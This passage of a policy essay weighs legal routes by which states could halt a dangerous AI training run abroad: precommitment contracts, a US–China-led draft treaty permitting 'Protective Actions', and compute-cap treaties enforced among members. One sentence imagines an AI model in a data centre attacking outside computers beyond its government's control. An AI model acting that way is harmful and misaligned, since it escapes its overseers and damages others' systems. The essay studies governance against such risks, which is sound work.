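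For AI, the exemption would be enormous because it would cover the American companies that lead the rankings. Democracies make most of the world's advanced chips and nearly all of the machines that produce them, so the coalition could deprive the host of new chips without any new authority. It would need new authority only for the landing, which it has no legal power to grant.

Buchanan and Keohane preferred an arrangement they called precommitment. An elected government signs a contract that lets particular states intervene on its territory if, for example, soldiers overthrow it. Any nine members of the Council could vote to cancel the contract, because cancellation would count as a procedural decision, which permanent members can't veto. Unlike in the other schemes discussed here, the people subject to the intervention would have agreed to it through their own government.

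A contract for AI might let named guarantors shut down a data centre if the company running it defied the government, or if an AI model there began attacking outside computers and the government couldn't stop it. The guarantors could prepare in advance and act within hours. Chip-exporting states could require buyers to sign, much as Buchanan and Keohane suggested making such contracts a condition of joining a trade agreement. That would put heavy pressure on poorer buyers, though a state could still refuse and do without the chips.

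The contract wouldn't help against a government that wanted the training run to continue, because Buchanan and Keohane let a legitimate government revoke its consent at any time. The host could cancel as soon as it learned that the coalition was coming. A contract it couldn't revoke would prevent this but create a worse problem, because another party could use it to invade and stay. Cyprus agreed at independence in 1960 that Britain, Greece and Turkey could each act to restore its constitutional order. In 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek junta, Turkey invoked this treaty and invaded, and its troops are still in the north of the island.

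The African Union has a milder version of the veto problem. Its founding treaty lets it intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. When its Peace and Security Council approved a force for Burundi in December 2015, Burundi's government objected, and African leaders decided a few weeks later not to send the troops.

### A treaty led by the United States and China

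The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would replace the Council's political judgment with limits on chips and training. It would ban superintelligence worldwide until people know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns that superintelligence could kill everyone. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the will to sign the agreement.

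An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. The Council would need consensus for any positive decision, and each member could veto decisions by the technical body beneath it. Inspectors from both countries would have to give written, on-site approval for any training run above 10^22 operations.

The draft sets out a much faster process than the Security Council usually follows. A state accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council then agreed on an inspection, the state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The whole process could take about a week of the ninety days.

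The sponsors would also have less to prove, because the draft presumes that any unauthorized training above its limits aims at superintelligence. They would have to show only how big the training run was, not what the model could do. Size is much easier for inspectors to check, but a harmless model could then count as a threat to humanity just because it was large.

Article XII of the draft provides for "Protective Actions" against both parties and non-parties, including cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on hardware. The draft calls these actions a last resort and forbids their use as a pretext for conquest or regime change. Except in emergencies, a state should first try other means, such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. An appeal to the Council would therefore be one option among several, and a state could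 still take Protective Actions if the Council refused.

### Force against a state that never signed

A host that had joined the agreement would have accepted some risk of a Protective Action, much as a state does by precommitment. The agreement couldn't take away the Article 2(4) protection of a host that hadn't joined, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented to it.

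The parties can still give up their own objections, and under the draft they wouldn't treat a measured Protective Action as aggression or retaliate against it. That would leave the host with fewer protectors, but the host could still lawfully defend itself by force. Under Article 103, the parties' Charter duty not to attack the host would also override anything they had promised each other.

The draft also invokes Article 51, on the ground that the speed and scale of the danger may make pre-emptive self-defence necessary. But most international lawyers reject this wide reading of self-defence, and a group of states can't make it correct by writing it into their own agreement. If they could, any two allies could legalize an invasion. If almost every UN member signed, the agreement would at least be evidence that states now read Article 51 more widely, though that argument would be much weaker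 while the target and its friends stayed out.

Buchanan and Keohane mention a similar argument that the Genocide Convention permits preventive force because it obliges its parties to prevent genocide. They call this contestable, since Article 103 ranks the Charter's ban on force above the Convention. An AI treaty would face the same difficulty with less support, because far more states recognize genocide as a crime than recognize large training runs as a danger.

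The commentary on the draft lists precedents, including Stuxnet and the June 2025 strikes on Iran. These show that states sometimes attack dangerous technology, but not that they are allowed to. Scher and colleagues cite resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea after it withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to show that a state can still face enforcement after leaving a treaty. The resolution is a good precedent for coercing a state outside a treaty, but its authority came from the Security Council, and it did not authorize force.

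### Are two vetoes better than five?

Two veto-holders can agree more easily than five. On the assumption used earlier, two would both let a measure through 64 per cent of the time, while all five would do so 33 per cent of the time. The loss in representation is also smaller than it looks, since most people in the five permanent members live in the United States or China.

The larger loss is the elected members. The five permanent members need votes from at least four elected members to pass a Security Council resolution, whereas the United States and China could run the Executive Council alone until they chose to admit others. The two countries could also amend the agreement without the other parties' consent, which the five can't do with the UN Charter. A critic who calls the Security Council an oligarchy should therefore find this arrangement worse.

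A veto in the Executive Council would also have a different effect from one in the Security Council, where it stops a state from getting permission to attack. A party with credible evidence could take a Protective Action without asking the Executive Council, which would only review it afterwards. Because the Executive Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself or a friend, which could stop the others from condemning an attack that had already happened.

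However, the draft treats the powerful much more equally in another respect. The United States and China would have to stop their own largest training runs, whereas a Security Council embargo on the host would leave their companies free to continue. Each could refuse a challenge inspection on its own soil but would have the other's inspectors in its declared facilities, and in principle either could take a Protective Action against the other. They would restrain each other, but nobody else could do much to restrain them, and they could later agree to exceptions that suited both.

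So two vetoes are better for stopping the most dangerous projects, which are mostly in those two countries, but worse for protecting everyone else from those countries. If the agreement kept its limits but required several states without leading AI companies to approve any use of force, it would act more slowly but with a much better claim. It still couldn't make force against a non-party lawful.

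### Enforcement among members only

A treaty can limit AI without its parties claiming any right to attack outsiders. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), each party agrees to ban AI systems above a computing threshold on its own territory, for its army as well as its companies. It must also prepare and regularly test emergency plans to halt a training run. The parties review the threshold together at least once a year, settle disputes peacefully, and report suspected dangerous projects, wherever they are, to the Security Council.

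This treaty has the best claim to obedience from its members, because they all accept the same duties and help to revise them. It can also be the fastest, since a government that wants to stop a company can cut off its electricity. If the host had joined and then let the run continue, it would have broken the treaty, so the other parties could take countermeasures such as freezing its assets.

A state can avoid all this by not joining. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had the same problem. Its parties agreed not to trade in those chemicals with states that stayed out, and every UN member eventually joined. An AI treaty could make a similar rule about advanced chips, which few countries can produce. States that refused to join would lose access to new chips, so there would be no need to bomb them.

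Like a Council embargo, such a rule would come too late for a host that already had the chips. Its neighbours could offer it money, computing power or a security guarantee in return for stopping, and show its engineers the evidence. If none of that worked, a treaty body could refer the case to the Security Council, as the International Atomic Energy Agency referred Iran's in 2006. The Council then took ten months to impose its first sanctions on Iran.
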